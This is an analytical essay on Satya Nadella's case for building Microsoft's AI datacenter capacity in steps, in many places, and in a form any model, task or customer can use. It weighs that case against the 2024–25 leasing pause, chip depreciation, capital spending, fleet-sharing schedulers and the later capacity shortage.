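# Satya Nadella's case for a fungible AI datacenter fleet

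## What Nadella argued and what prompted it

Satya Nadella is the chief executive of Microsoft, one of the largest builders of datacenters for artificial intelligence. During 2025 he argued that Microsoft should build those datacenters in steps and in many places, and keep them able to serve any model, task or customer. He called such capacity "fungible", meaning that Microsoft can move it between uses at low cost. He was answering investors and interviewers who asked why Microsoft had stopped work on some datacenters while demand for AI was climbing, and why it had let its closest partner, the AI developer OpenAI, take much of its business elsewhere.

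AI developers need computing for training, which produces or improves a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. A big training job ties thousands of chips together on one problem, whereas inference arrives as a stream of separate requests from wherever users are. Both run mainly on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, and Nvidia is the main supplier. The AI boom raised demand for training and inference at once, as O'Brien (2025) explains in *Microsoft is shelving plans for a $1 billion Ohio AI data center*.

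Microsoft, Amazon and Google are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud datacenters around the world and rent computing, storage and databases to many customers. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, has 70 regions and more than 400 datacenters, according to *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025). A cloud company can also rent out machines without the usual services, which is called bare-metal hosting. Much of Nadella's case depends on his view that bare-metal hosting is a different business from running a hyperscale cloud.

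The industry usually measures a datacenter's size by the electrical power it needs, as Vlastelica and Purnell (2025) note in *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*. A count of chips would mean little, because a new chip does far more work than an old one. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, also told analysts in October 2025 that for several years the company had been shorter of power and space than of chips. Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a building of 300 megawatts (0.3 gigawatts, or GW) holds over 150,000 of Nvidia's GB200 accelerators and draws as much power as 200,000 American households.

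### Building for OpenAI, then stopping

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $10 billion in January 2023, shortly after the release of ChatGPT. It was also OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, and the clusters it built for that one customer grew quickly. Ontiveros and colleagues believe that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 in Iowa on a cluster of about 25,000 accelerators drawing about 19 megawatts. A second site, in Arizona, grew building by building to roughly 130,000 accelerators. The next design, Fairwater, needs about 300 megawatts for a single building of accelerators.

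To house all this and its other growth, Microsoft took more than 60% of all newly leased, ready-to-use datacenter capacity between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, according to Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin (2025), in *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*. (Both analyses come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks datacenters site by site and sells its forecasts.) Microsoft stopped signing new leases after June 2024 and dropped non-binding letters of intent for several gigawatts in places including Phoenix, Chicago, Britain and the Nordic countries.

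Outsiders learned of this bit by bit. SemiAnalysis told its clients about abandoned leases on 17 December 2024, and before the month ended Microsoft disclosed that it was pausing the later phases of a large project in Wisconsin. On 21 January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the end of their exclusive arrangement. OpenAI could now build or rent elsewhere, though Microsoft kept a right of first refusal.

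The wider public heard a month later, on 21 February, when the brokerage TD Cowen published a note based on inquiries among suppliers. TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled leases in the United States for "a couple of hundred megawatts" and had let more than a gigawatt of agreements on larger sites expire. Microsoft declined to comment on the note, but told Vlastelica and Purnell that it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas, would keep growing in all regions, and still planned to spend over $80 billion in the fiscal year ending in June.

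On 26 March TD Cowen raised its figure for the projects Microsoft had abandoned to 2 GW across the United States and Europe. Microsoft repeated its February wording exactly, according to DCD's *Microsoft cancels up to 2GW of data center projects, says TD Cowen* (2025). Google took over capacity that Microsoft had given up abroad, and Meta did the same in the United States, according to TD Cowen's checks as reported in Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*.

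In April, Noelle Walsh, the head of Microsoft's cloud operations, confirmed on LinkedIn that the company was "slowing or pausing some early-stage projects". One was a $1 billion development on three sites in Licking County, Ohio. Microsoft said it would reserve two of them for farmland.

These reports mix up several quantities. According to Patel and colleagues, the 2 GW in the headlines consisted of non-binding letters, and Microsoft still held about 5 GW of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. They thought Microsoft's freeze on 1.5 GW of self-built datacenters, planned to open in 2025 and 2026, mattered more in the short run. By November, SemiAnalysis put the total capacity forgone by 2028 at over 3.5 GW.

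Dylan Patel, the firm's founder, raised that number when he and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Nadella. In the transcript, which Dwarkesh Patel published as *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Dylan Patel says SemiAnalysis had forecast 12 to 13 GW for Microsoft by 2028 and now expected about nine and a half. Neither figure comes from Microsoft, but Nadella did not dispute the gap. He used "three and a half" himself when he asked whether he really wanted to overbuild by that much in 2027.

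### Nadella's statements in order

The argument reached the public in pieces over about a year.

- **30 October 2024.** On Microsoft's earnings call, with the leasing freeze already under way, Nadella said that a cloud company should refresh its chips every year and let revenue from inference limit what it spends on training. He added that Microsoft was turning away customers who wanted only raw accelerators for training.
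- **29 January 2025.** An analyst on Microsoft's next call asked about Stargate, OpenAI's new datacenter venture with other partners. Nadella replied that Microsoft was building "a pretty fungible fleet", spread across the world, and that it was unwise to buy too much of anything at one time.
- **February 2025.** In his first interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Satya Nadella*, he described a fleet ready both for large training jobs and for serving users everywhere, which one datacenter in Texas could not do. He also predicted an industry overbuild and said he looked forward to leasing cheaply in 2027 and 2028.
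- **30 April 2025.** Asked on Microsoft's call about the reported cancellations, he said that the company had "always been making adjustments", and that it had to allow for changes in the amount, type and location of demand.
- **29 October 2025.** The fleet was now "very fungible", in the transcript published by Microsoft (2025), and Nadella added the customer side of the case: a cloud company should not build for one young internet firm as if it were merely that firm's host.
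- **12 November 2025.** The second interview with Dwarkesh Patel is the fullest version. Here Nadella tied chips, workloads, locations and customers together and offered them as the explanation for the pause.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

Nadella never laid the case out formally. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows.

1. **Chips change quickly.** Each Nvidia generation differs from the last in how much power a rack draws and how much cooling it needs, so a datacenter designed around one generation may suit a later one badly. Microsoft should therefore build some capacity for each generation. Committing many gigawatts to one would also mean years of depreciation on ageing equipment.
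2. **Tasks and model designs change.** The same machines may have to train a model, generate data for the next one and then answer users. A new model architecture can also upset the network layout that suited the old one. Nadella's example was the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. Microsoft should therefore build for all stages of AI work and for many families of models.
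3. **Users and laws are spread out.** Signals take time to cross the world, and some customers' data may not leave their region. The European Union's rules led Microsoft to create what it calls an EU Data Boundary. Microsoft should therefore build in many places.
4. **One dominant customer makes a poor business.** A customer as large as OpenAI will eventually run its own datacenters, Nadella reasoned, and bare-metal hosting leaves out the storage, databases and other services from which he expects much of Microsoft's margin. Microsoft should therefore build for many customers.

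Conclusion: Microsoft should add capacity in steps, in many places, and in a form that any model, task or customer can use.

The claims about chips and model designs are technical. They include whether a hall built for GB200 racks can take their successors, even if the reason to care about that is financial. The claim about a dominant customer is commercial, and it could be true even if chips never changed. The claim about geography involves physics, law and sales. Dylan Patel questioned the physics, asking why location should matter for an AI agent that works for hours on a task, since it loses nothing from a few extra milliseconds of delay. Nadella agreed with much of this but pointed to data laws and the need to keep databases and storage near the accelerators.

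Nadella's premises do not fully explain the pause, because they concern what kind of capacity Microsoft should build and much less how much. Dylan Patel raised this gap when he asked why Microsoft had not built the missing 3.5 GW and used it for Azure, its office software or its coding assistant. If capacity is fungible, a builder has less reason to cancel it, since another customer can take it when the first one leaves. Nadella replied that he might want those gigawatts in India, Europe or the United Arab Emirates, or a year later with newer chips. His argument therefore also assumes that the projects Microsoft dropped were the wrong sort, in the wrong place or too early. Nadella asserted this in general terms and did not go through the sites.

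### Was fungibility the reason for the pause?

Nadella's argument probably guided the pause and cancellations in part. He had publicly stated his premises about chips and customers early enough for them to have guided at least the later cancellations. His premise about geography fits the pause badly, and he made the full four-part case only afterwards.

The best evidence that this was a real reason is the timing of Nadella's statements. He spoke of yearly refreshes and of refusing raw rentals in October 2024, and of a fungible fleet in January, three weeks before TD Cowen's first report. He therefore did not invent the idea to answer the press. But he made these statements after the leasing freeze had begun, and the January one answered a question about OpenAI's departure, so they don't establish what Microsoft's managers were thinking in the summer of 2024.

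Patel and colleagues report that Microsoft continued some groundwork at its own sites but stopped putting up the buildings, and that it delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment. The buildings and this equipment are the parts that depend most on the chip generation, so the pattern is consistent with Nadella's explanation, but it is equally consistent with Microsoft simply expecting less demand.

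Critics offer some support for Nadella's premise about customers. Ontiveros and colleagues call the pause a blunder, but they accept that losing OpenAI's largest contracts was to some extent a conscious choice. They estimate that OpenAI would have supplied close to half of Azure's revenue within a few years, at lower returns than the rest of the cloud business. They also blame slow construction in Wisconsin for pushing OpenAI towards Oracle. If they are right, Nadella's account explains the business Microsoft chose to decline but omits what it lost through construction delays.

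Microsoft's explanations also shifted. In early 2025 its spokespeople talked about pacing and Walsh about "agility and refinement", but their published remarks didn't mention chip generations or dependence on one customer. In April Nadella presented the changes as routine. At least one outside analyst, Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities, had already described them in February as "business as usual" for a company of that size. By November Nadella was acknowledging a change of plan, saying that Microsoft had "course-corrected".

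Events in Ohio look more like a sudden change of plan than a settled policy. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s Data Center Pause Caught Ohio Officials by Surprise* (2025) reports that the city of Heath signed agreements in January 2025 to improve roads and water lines for Microsoft's datacenter, and that in late March the company told officials it was halting the work. Nadella described the fungible fleet to investors between those two dates.

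Geography is the hardest part of the record to reconcile with his account. Microsoft wanted to spread its capacity around the world, but it gave up sites in Britain and the Nordic countries, and its pause also affected Australia, Japan, India and Latin America. TD Cowen found in February that Microsoft was moving part of its planned international spending back to the United States. Some of those sites may have been poor, but Nadella later named India and Europe among the places where he might prefer to build.

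TD Cowen attributed the pullback to oversupply, meaning that Microsoft had arranged for more capacity than its demand forecast justified. The brokerage called this an interpretation, and within days it added that OpenAI's move to other suppliers was behind the pullback. The two explanations are consistent, since a forecast that had included most of OpenAI's growth would shrink once OpenAI could go elsewhere. Hood's guidance on the January call also supports this account. She expected AI capacity to roughly match near-term demand by the end of June 2025, though demand turned out higher than she forecast. Managers who believed her forecast had a reason to slow down, whatever they thought about fungibility.

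## Buying chips in steps: obsolescence, overbuilding and shortage

Nadella argues that even a company sure of its demand should spread out its chip purchases, because better chips keep arriving. When he explained this to Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Nvidia's GB200 was in service, the GB300 was arriving, and Vera Rubin and Vera Rubin Ultra were to follow. He did not want to get stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation". He also called Nvidia's faster pace of releases a big factor.

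Engineers size a datacenter's cables, pipes and pumps for a certain amount of power and heat per rack, the cabinet that holds the chips. If the next rack draws twice as much power, the same hall can power only half as many, and the owner must refit it or leave floor space empty. Estimates by Ontiveros and colleagues suggest that power per accelerator is rising, from about 760 watts in the Iowa cluster to as much as 2,000 in a Fairwater building.

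### Chips and buildings age at different speeds

Microsoft divides its capital expenditure into short-lived assets, mainly processors, and long-lived assets such as datacenter sites. On an October 2025 call, Hood said that the long-lived assets would support sales for 15 years or more, according to Microsoft's transcript. Nadella said on the same call that any one datacenter would go through "many refresh cycles" of equipment.

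In July 2026 Microsoft raised the estimated useful life of its datacenters and offices from 15 to 25 years, citing its operating history (Microsoft, 2026, call transcript). The longer estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that a site ages along with the chips it was designed for. That idea probably holds for the cooling and electrical equipment inside a hall, but much less for the land, the shell and the grid connection.

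The split has moved steadily towards chips. Hood gave the shares on her calls; those for the latest quarter come from *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report in the Chinese business daily Yicai. The dollar amounts in the last two columns are calculated from her rounded shares.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Short-lived share | Short-lived | Long-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $34.9bn | about half | $17bn | $17bn |
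| April–June 2026 | $41bn | about two thirds | $27bn | $14bn |
| July–September 2026 | $45.2bn | about three quarters | $34bn | $11bn |

The last row of the table is not fully comparable with the others, and it does not show that Microsoft has lost interest in buildings. American accounting rules treat a lease that covers most of a building's life much like a purchase, and Microsoft includes these "finance leases" in capital expenditure. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so under the new estimate many future leases will count as "operating leases", which Microsoft's capital expenditure figure leaves out. The last row also includes higher prices for memory and storage, so some of the extra spending did not buy more computing.

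Hood has responded to the fear of obsolete chips by saying that Microsoft buys them against contracts it has or expects. In October 2025 she called the lifetimes of the chips and the contracts "very similar", so customers pay for the hardware over roughly the period in which it loses its value. She put the average duration of the contracted backlog at about two years then, and at 2.3 years in July 2026.

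The backlog's two-year duration may be consistent with four or five years of depreciation. If duration measures the average wait for revenue, a new five-year contract with even payments would have a duration of two and a half years. The backlog also includes office software, which needs far fewer accelerators per dollar. These figures therefore can't show whether contract lengths match the depreciation period, and such a match protects Microsoft only while its customers can pay.

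Hood's second point matters more for the timing claim. Microsoft does not install processors and storage until a contract starts, so it can secure a building years ahead and choose the chips late. She later called this the ability to "late bind" the most expensive components. This lets a company avoid betting on one chip generation without giving up the site.

### When waiting for the next chip pays

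The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much better the next generation of chips must be to justify leaving power unused for a year. It does not model Microsoft's finances.

Suppose a company has a fixed supply of power and plans over L years. If it uses all its power for today's chips, it does one unit of work a year. Next year's chips do g times as much work per watt and cost the same per watt. A unit of work is worth w in the first year and 1 in any later year, where w is above 1 if customers are already waiting.

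- If the company buys everything now, it earns w in the first year and 1 in each of the remaining L − 1 years. The total is w + (L − 1).
- If it buys half now and half a year later, it earns w/2 in the first year and (1 + g)/2 in each later year. The total is w/2 + (L − 1)(1 + g)/2.

Holding back half the purchase costs w/2 in the first year and gains (g − 1)/2 in every later year. It comes out ahead when

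g > 1 + w/(L − 1).

Over five years with w = 1, buying in steps is better only if the next generation of chips does more than 1.25 times as much work per watt as the current one. If first-year work is worth four times as much as later work, the threshold rises to 2. With g = 1.4, the staged purchase yields 5.3 in normal times, compared with 5 for buying everything at once, but with w = 4 it yields 6.8 compared with 8. The case for waiting is therefore weaker in a shortage, when customers will pay most for capacity that exists today.

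Microsoft's measurements fall in the range where the answer depends on w. Nadella said in July 2026 that its Maia 200 accelerator gave 30% better performance per dollar than the latest-generation hardware in the fleet. He also reported 40% better performance per watt when Microsoft's own models ran on Maia, but didn't name the baseline. Neither figure compares one Nvidia generation with the next, so they are only a rough guide. At g = 1.4, waiting is better as long as first-year work is worth less than 1.6 times later work.

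Claims about the speed of a single chip overstate g, because newer chips also draw more power. On the estimates above, an accelerator at Fairwater uses up to 2.6 times as much power as one in Iowa did, so it could need to do 2.6 times the work to match the older chip's output per watt. Software improvements don't change g if they help old and new chips equally. Microsoft raised output per chip by over 30% in one quarter of 2025 for two widely used OpenAI models, and Nadella said such work also helped the A100, a chip from 2020.

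In the example, the threshold for waiting is the same whatever share of the purchase the company holds back. The company should therefore delay the whole purchase if waiting is worthwhile and buy everything now if it isn't. This is awkward for Nadella, because the example never favors buying in steps. The argument for steps has to come from uncertainty, since nobody knows g or w in advance and a company that buys every year doesn't commit its whole fleet based on one guess.

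Nadella also gave an operational reason for buying chips in steps. He said that after about five years of regular purchases, the fleet is balanced and replacement becomes steady, whereas a company that builds everything at once then faces "a massive hiatus". If a company bought the same amount each year and chips lasted five years, retiring old chips would free a fifth of the fleet's power each year for the newest ones.

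The example also leaves out the year of life that chips bought a year later still have at the end of the period, which favours waiting. Nor does it include the rise in component prices that Hood reported in 2026, which favours buying early.

### How long an old chip keeps earning

All this assumes that a chip stays useful for the full period, which is disputed. The argument for a shorter life is that power is scarce and a new accelerator would make better use of the electricity an old one takes up, so the owner should replace the old one once the extra earnings cover the price of the new one. The opposing argument is that the owner has already paid for the old chip, so it is worth running as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

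Nadella's remarks support both positions. He fears being stuck with one generation of chips, which implies that old chips lose value quickly. Yet in the same interview he said that the biggest competitor for any new accelerator was "even the previous generation of Nvidia", which implies that older chips remain good value. The two views are compatible if old chips stay usable but earn less, in which case the danger is a poor return.

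A collapse in rents for older chips would show that newer ones had displaced them. The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that computing in general was expensive. Hood told analysts in July that the shortage was visible in spot-market prices. In June, Google agreed to pay SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI's datacenters, $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026).

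That comes to about $8,400 per chip per month, or $11.50 an hour around the clock. The contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029 and would cost Google about $30 billion at a constant rate. This price and Hood's remark are evidence against a general glut in 2026. But a single contract cannot show a trend, and neither the price nor the remark separates old chips from new, so they do not show how fast any one generation loses value.

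### The overbuild that Nadella expected

In February 2025 Nadella told Dwarkesh Patel that companies and governments were all racing to build and that the only result would be falling prices, which suited Microsoft because it leases much of its capacity.

Patel asked Nadella why, if AI might raise world economic growth to 10% a year as Nadella hoped, he would spend $80 billion and not $800 billion. When Patel mentioned the railways, which investors built far ahead of ticket sales, Nadella replied that "a lot of money" had been lost. He accepted that supply and demand need not match at every moment, but before investing more he wanted proof that the capital already spent was meeting current demand.

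In the summer of 2026, Nadella still worried about a bust. According to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026), he declined to call the boom a bubble in a July appearance on the network but said that AI must lift economic output or things would end badly. Days later he told analysts that everyone was reading about 1873, when an American railway boom ended in a financial panic.

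An analyst on that call asked how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had built too much. Hood answered that chips were the largest cost and had relatively short lead times, so the company could slow its purchases. It could also stagger construction or use spare machines for its own products. Her answer is convincing for chips but less so for leases, which commit Microsoft to pay for buildings for many years.

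Microsoft signed more than $130 billion of datacenter leases in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases as it races to meet* (2026). Leases signed but not yet begun totaled $329.1 billion at the end of June, up from $196.6 billion three months earlier, writes 鲍 in *微软新增逾1300亿美元数据中心租约，计划将算力扩大逾两倍*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. That total is nearly twice what Microsoft expects to spend on capital in 2026, though some of the leases depend on contractual conditions and the payments are spread over many years.

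Nadella had hoped to lease cheaply in 2027 and 2028, after others had overbuilt. But Microsoft signed its largest quarter of leases on record before then, during what Hood called a "relatively extreme" excess of demand over supply. His prediction may still come true, since those years have not begun.

### The shortage that came instead

In October 2025 Hood said of the gap between supply and demand, "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not." She expected the shortage to last at least until June 2026. Microsoft also rented computing capacity from neoclouds, signing deals with Iris Energy (now IREN), Nebius and Lambda in the weeks before Nadella's November interview. Dylan Patel asked how this fit with Microsoft's earlier decision to give up sites of its own. Nadella answered that Microsoft could now see the demand and would lease buildings or rent computing capacity wherever it lacked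 its own.

Renting from a neocloud shortens the wait but doesn't remove the risk of late construction. In July 2026 Hood forecast capital expenditure of more than $50 billion for the next quarter, but Microsoft spent $45.2 billion. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that she attributed the shortfall partly to late deliveries of outside capacity. *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that some of it has slipped to the second half of the fiscal year, which starts in January.

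According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026), IREN has pushed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027. The article also says Bloomberg and CNBC have reported that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with such suppliers.

On the October 2026 call, Hood said again that demand exceeded supply. She put spending for the calendar year at about $170 billion and expected more than $50 billion in the current quarter. Azure's revenue had grown 48% in a year, partly because engineers had freed capacity in existing machines, which customers immediately bought. However, the contracted backlog was $677 billion in Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results, down from $678 billion three months earlier. It had grown 73% over the year, so one flat quarter is weak evidence that demand is cooling, though it is the kind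 of early sign that cooling would produce.

Microsoft was still looking for computing capacity on November 18, when Nadella said it would lease from SpaceX if capacity were available, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft CEO Nadella Says SpaceX Lease Depends on Available Capacity* (2026). SpaceX had 1.7 GW of nameplate capacity at the end of September. The two companies had already held talks over the summer, according to people familiar with the talks cited in The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm*. Microsoft would have less reason to seek this capacity if it expected a glut.

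### Did Microsoft underinvest?

In June 2026 Nadella answered "Not really" when asked whether Microsoft had underinvested. Knowing what Microsoft was short of helps in judging that answer. If it had powered halls but no chips to put in them, it had been too cautious about buying chips, and could recover fairly quickly if suppliers had stock. If it lacked powered space for its chips, it had been too cautious about sites, and buying chips earlier would only have left them ageing in storage.

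According to Hood, Microsoft was short of space and power until late 2025. It is less clear what the company is short of in 2026, because component prices have risen and the late third-party deliveries could have been delayed by a lack of buildings, electricity or chips.

The timing claim can therefore justify Microsoft's chip purchases, but it is a weak justification for having too few powered buildings. Equipment accounts for about 75% of a datacenter's lifetime cost, according to a figure Dwarkesh Patel put to Nadella. An empty building is expensive, but it costs far less than a full one and lets the company choose its chips later. If Nadella feared being caught with the wrong generation of chips, spare powered space was the natural protection. The datacenters that Microsoft froze during the pause would have opened just when it needed the space.

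The shortage also cost Microsoft sales. The company restricted new cloud subscriptions in important American and European markets, and some customers who could not get capacity signed with competitors, according to 鲍.

Still, the damage looks recoverable. Microsoft added about a gigawatt in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would take four or five months to add the 1.5 GW it froze, and less than a year to add the 3.5 GW that SemiAnalysis counted as forgone by 2028. *‘Business as Usual’ in AI. Microsoft, Oracle & SpaceX. ARD #161* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that Microsoft had about 12 GW and planned more than 38 GW by 2032, not counting what it rents from neoclouds. The 12 GW already exceeds what SemiAnalysis forecast for 2028 after the pause, though the two sources may measure capacity differently.

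Restraint may also have helped Microsoft's finances. The company generated $19.6 billion of free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 and expects free cash flow to stay positive through June 2027, while Meta's has turned negative. On balance, "Not really" is too generous an answer, because Microsoft had too little powered space to meet demand, and its later leasing amounts to a correction. The mistake was much harder to see in early 2025, when Hood was forecasting that supply would soon catch up.

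## One fleet for training and inference, and what it implies for scaling

A company that buys its chips at the right time can still waste them by leaving them idle. Accelerators that serve office workers get less use at night, and Nadella wants to fill those hours with other work. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that fungibility depends heavily on software, especially "the ability to evict a workload and then schedule another workload".

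### How the sharing works

Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues (2022), in *Singularity*, described a Microsoft scheduler that treated the company's accelerators around the world as a single cluster. It worked roughly like this:

1. A user asks for a number of chips and chooses a service tier. The scheduler places the job on spare chips, in any region, and may lend it more than the user requested.
2. When an inference service gets busier, the scheduler frees chips by shrinking or stopping training jobs, starting with the lowest tier.
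3. To stop a job that runs on many machines, the software waits for a moment when no messages are in transit between them. It then saves the memory of every machine, including the exact point the program has reached.
4. The software uploads this snapshot to storage. Another group of machines, possibly in another region, downloads it and continues from the same point.

Shukla and colleagues moved seven models this way, and each move took between 28 seconds and just under four minutes. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and its snapshot held 162 gigabytes of accelerator memory. At the same ratio, the snapshot of a model with a trillion parameters would be about 20 terabytes. More machines could upload that in parallel, but we can infer little from these timings about interrupting a frontier training run.

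Microsoft can also share machines among inference tasks, because some of those can wait. *Serving Models, Fast and Slow* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that separates urgent requests, such as chat, from batch requests, such as overnight document summaries. Batch requests wait until the machines running a model are less than 60% loaded, but a request that has waited ten hours gets the same priority as chat. In a simulation using real Microsoft traffic, the full system used up to 25% fewer accelerator-hours.

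To illustrate where such savings come from, suppose inference needs 100 units of capacity for twelve hours of the day and 40 at night, and deferrable work averages 30 units.

| Use of a shared fleet | Day | Night | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Deferrable work | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Separate fleets would need 100 units for inference and 30 for the deferrable work. The average load is 100 units, so those 130 units would run 77% full. A shared fleet needs only 100 units and is always full, as long as moving work adds no overhead.

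Sixty units must change jobs twice a night. Jaiswal and colleagues assume that a machine needs about 10 minutes to load a different model if its region already holds a copy, and about two hours otherwise. With 10-minute changes the shared fleet needs about 101 units, and with two-hour changes it needs 110, so most of the saving remains in both cases.

The saving shrinks if demand stops falling at night. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* (June 2026), Nadella talked about agents that work around the clock. If these agents raise the night-time load from 40 to 70, separate fleets still need 130 units but a shared fleet needs 115, so sharing saves half as much.

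### Networks, distance and data laws

In a large training run, each accelerator works on part of the data and then shares its results with all the others before the model updates. One slow link can keep all the other accelerators waiting, as Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Microsoft therefore wires its accelerators so that each can communicate with every other at full speed, according to its *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* (2025).

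Much inference needs far less than this. A running copy of a model may occupy fewer than ten accelerators in Jaiswal and colleagues' examples, and separate copies exchange little data. A training cluster can therefore serve users, though part of its expensive network then goes unused, but small, scattered inference sites can't take on a large training run.

Location constrains the fleet less than Nadella's early remark to Dwarkesh Patel about a single Texas datacenter suggested. Jaiswal and colleagues put the typical delay between American regions at about 50 milliseconds, while the services they studied allowed between a second and a minute before an answer began.

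The delay matters even less for the long-running agents that Dylan Patel asked about, as Nadella largely conceded. That leaves Nadella's two other reasons for building in many places:

- **Data residency.** The EU Data Boundary prevents Microsoft from sending some requests abroad and back, even when nobody is waiting for the answer.
- **Storage.** An agent needs its database close by. One that makes 10,000 queries in sequence, each delayed by a tenth of a second, loses about 17 minutes.

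The storage point is weaker than it looks because it only justifies keeping accelerators and databases together, and Microsoft could put both in Texas. Data residency is the stronger reason, because laws about where data must be kept apply however fast the network is.

How much extra capacity such laws require depends on how much local work can wait. Suppose two copies of the example were on opposite sides of the world, so that one region's day was the other's night. Without deferrable work, each region would need 100 units on its own, but the two together would need only 140 if requests could cross the border. With 30 units of deferrable work in each region, both fleets would already be full around the clock, and sending requests abroad would save no capacity. A large training run can't supply that deferrable work because it needs its machines in a few dense clusters, so each region would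 need enough smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning or generating training data.

### Lock-in to one model design

Nadella warned that a company that tunes its infrastructure to one model architecture is "one tweak away" from a useless network layout. He gave mixture-of-experts as an example of a new design that could cause this.

In a "dense" model, every piece of text passes through all the main layers in full. Developers often train several copies of such a model on different data and regularly average the copies' updates. Engineers can plan cables around the regular traffic this creates. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them.

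This saves computation but adds network traffic. The experts are usually on different chips, so at each such layer the chips must send intermediate results to the chosen experts and collect their outputs. Which chips communicate depends on the text, and any pair can be involved. A network that links each machine mainly to its neighbours would handle the averaging well but become congested under this traffic.

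Nadella named no cluster that such a change had ruined, and Microsoft's newest design, Fairwater, reduces the risk. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), any accelerator in its Fairwater datacenters can reach any other, but some links are much faster than others. Bandwidth between chips is 1.8 terabytes a second inside a rack of 72 chips but only about 0.1 between racks. A future model that needed very fast links among 200 chips would run poorly there, so the cluster would be less efficient but far from wasted.

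Generality also lowers performance per dollar. Nadella reported that Microsoft's Maia 200 is 30% better on this measure, so for the same money it does five years of an ordinary chip's work in about three years and ten months. Specialisation is therefore worthwhile unless the model design changes before then and leaves the chip unused.

By June 2026 Nadella was arguing for specialisation. He told Stratechery that there was no point in building accelerators without also building a model, and that the chips, the network and the model should come together. This is in tension with his warning about lock-in, though the two positions are compatible if Microsoft specialises only the part of its fleet whose work it controls. He had described that arrangement in November, with Maia designed around Microsoft's own models and Nvidia chips for general use, since "all models run on" them.

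Even so, each additional type of chip makes the fleet harder to share. The scheduler that Shukla and colleagues described resized jobs only across accelerators of one type, and the 2022 version supported only Nvidia's. Engineers would have to adapt the scheduler for each new type.

### Fairwater and its rivals

Nadella's argument allows for very large sites, and Microsoft builds some of the largest AI clusters in the world. Its Fairwater site in Atlanta began operating in October 2025. Each rack there draws about 140 kilowatts, and the building has two storeys so that racks can be placed above one another to keep cables short. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that its first Fairwater building in Wisconsin was fully operational, and it plans to finish a second one next door in 2028.

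The two campuses are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. A dedicated fibre network joins them, and Microsoft wants to use them together on a single training job. Russinovich's colleagues say the campuses are separate because no one place offers enough land and power.

Distance limits how the campuses can divide the work. Even along a straight line, light in a fibre takes about 11 milliseconds to make the round trip, too slow for exchanges that happen at every layer of a model. Each campus can instead train its own copy of the model on different data and exchange only the updates. Nadella described something close to this on the Atlanta tour, where tightly linked work stays inside a campus and the campuses combine their results over the wide-area network.

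Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI division, said on the same tour that the company tries to increase training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months. That means doubling it every five and a half to seven months. Atlanta was to provide ten times the capacity used to train GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates datacenter capacity from satellite images and permits, found that the record capacity for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. To meet its target, Microsoft must increase its training capacity at least as fast as that record has grown.

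Atlanta held that record in late 2025. By late November 2026 it was fifth in Epoch AI's ranking by power. The last column shows how many Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, would match the peak performance of each site's chips.

| Site | Owner | Computing power (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
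| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about a fifth of its power figures to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. The gap between Prometheus and Atlanta is therefore too small to be meaningful, but Colossus 2 has nearly twice Atlanta's computing capacity. SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, is still expanding quickly. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that SpaceXAI will soon have 1.44 million accelerators in operation.

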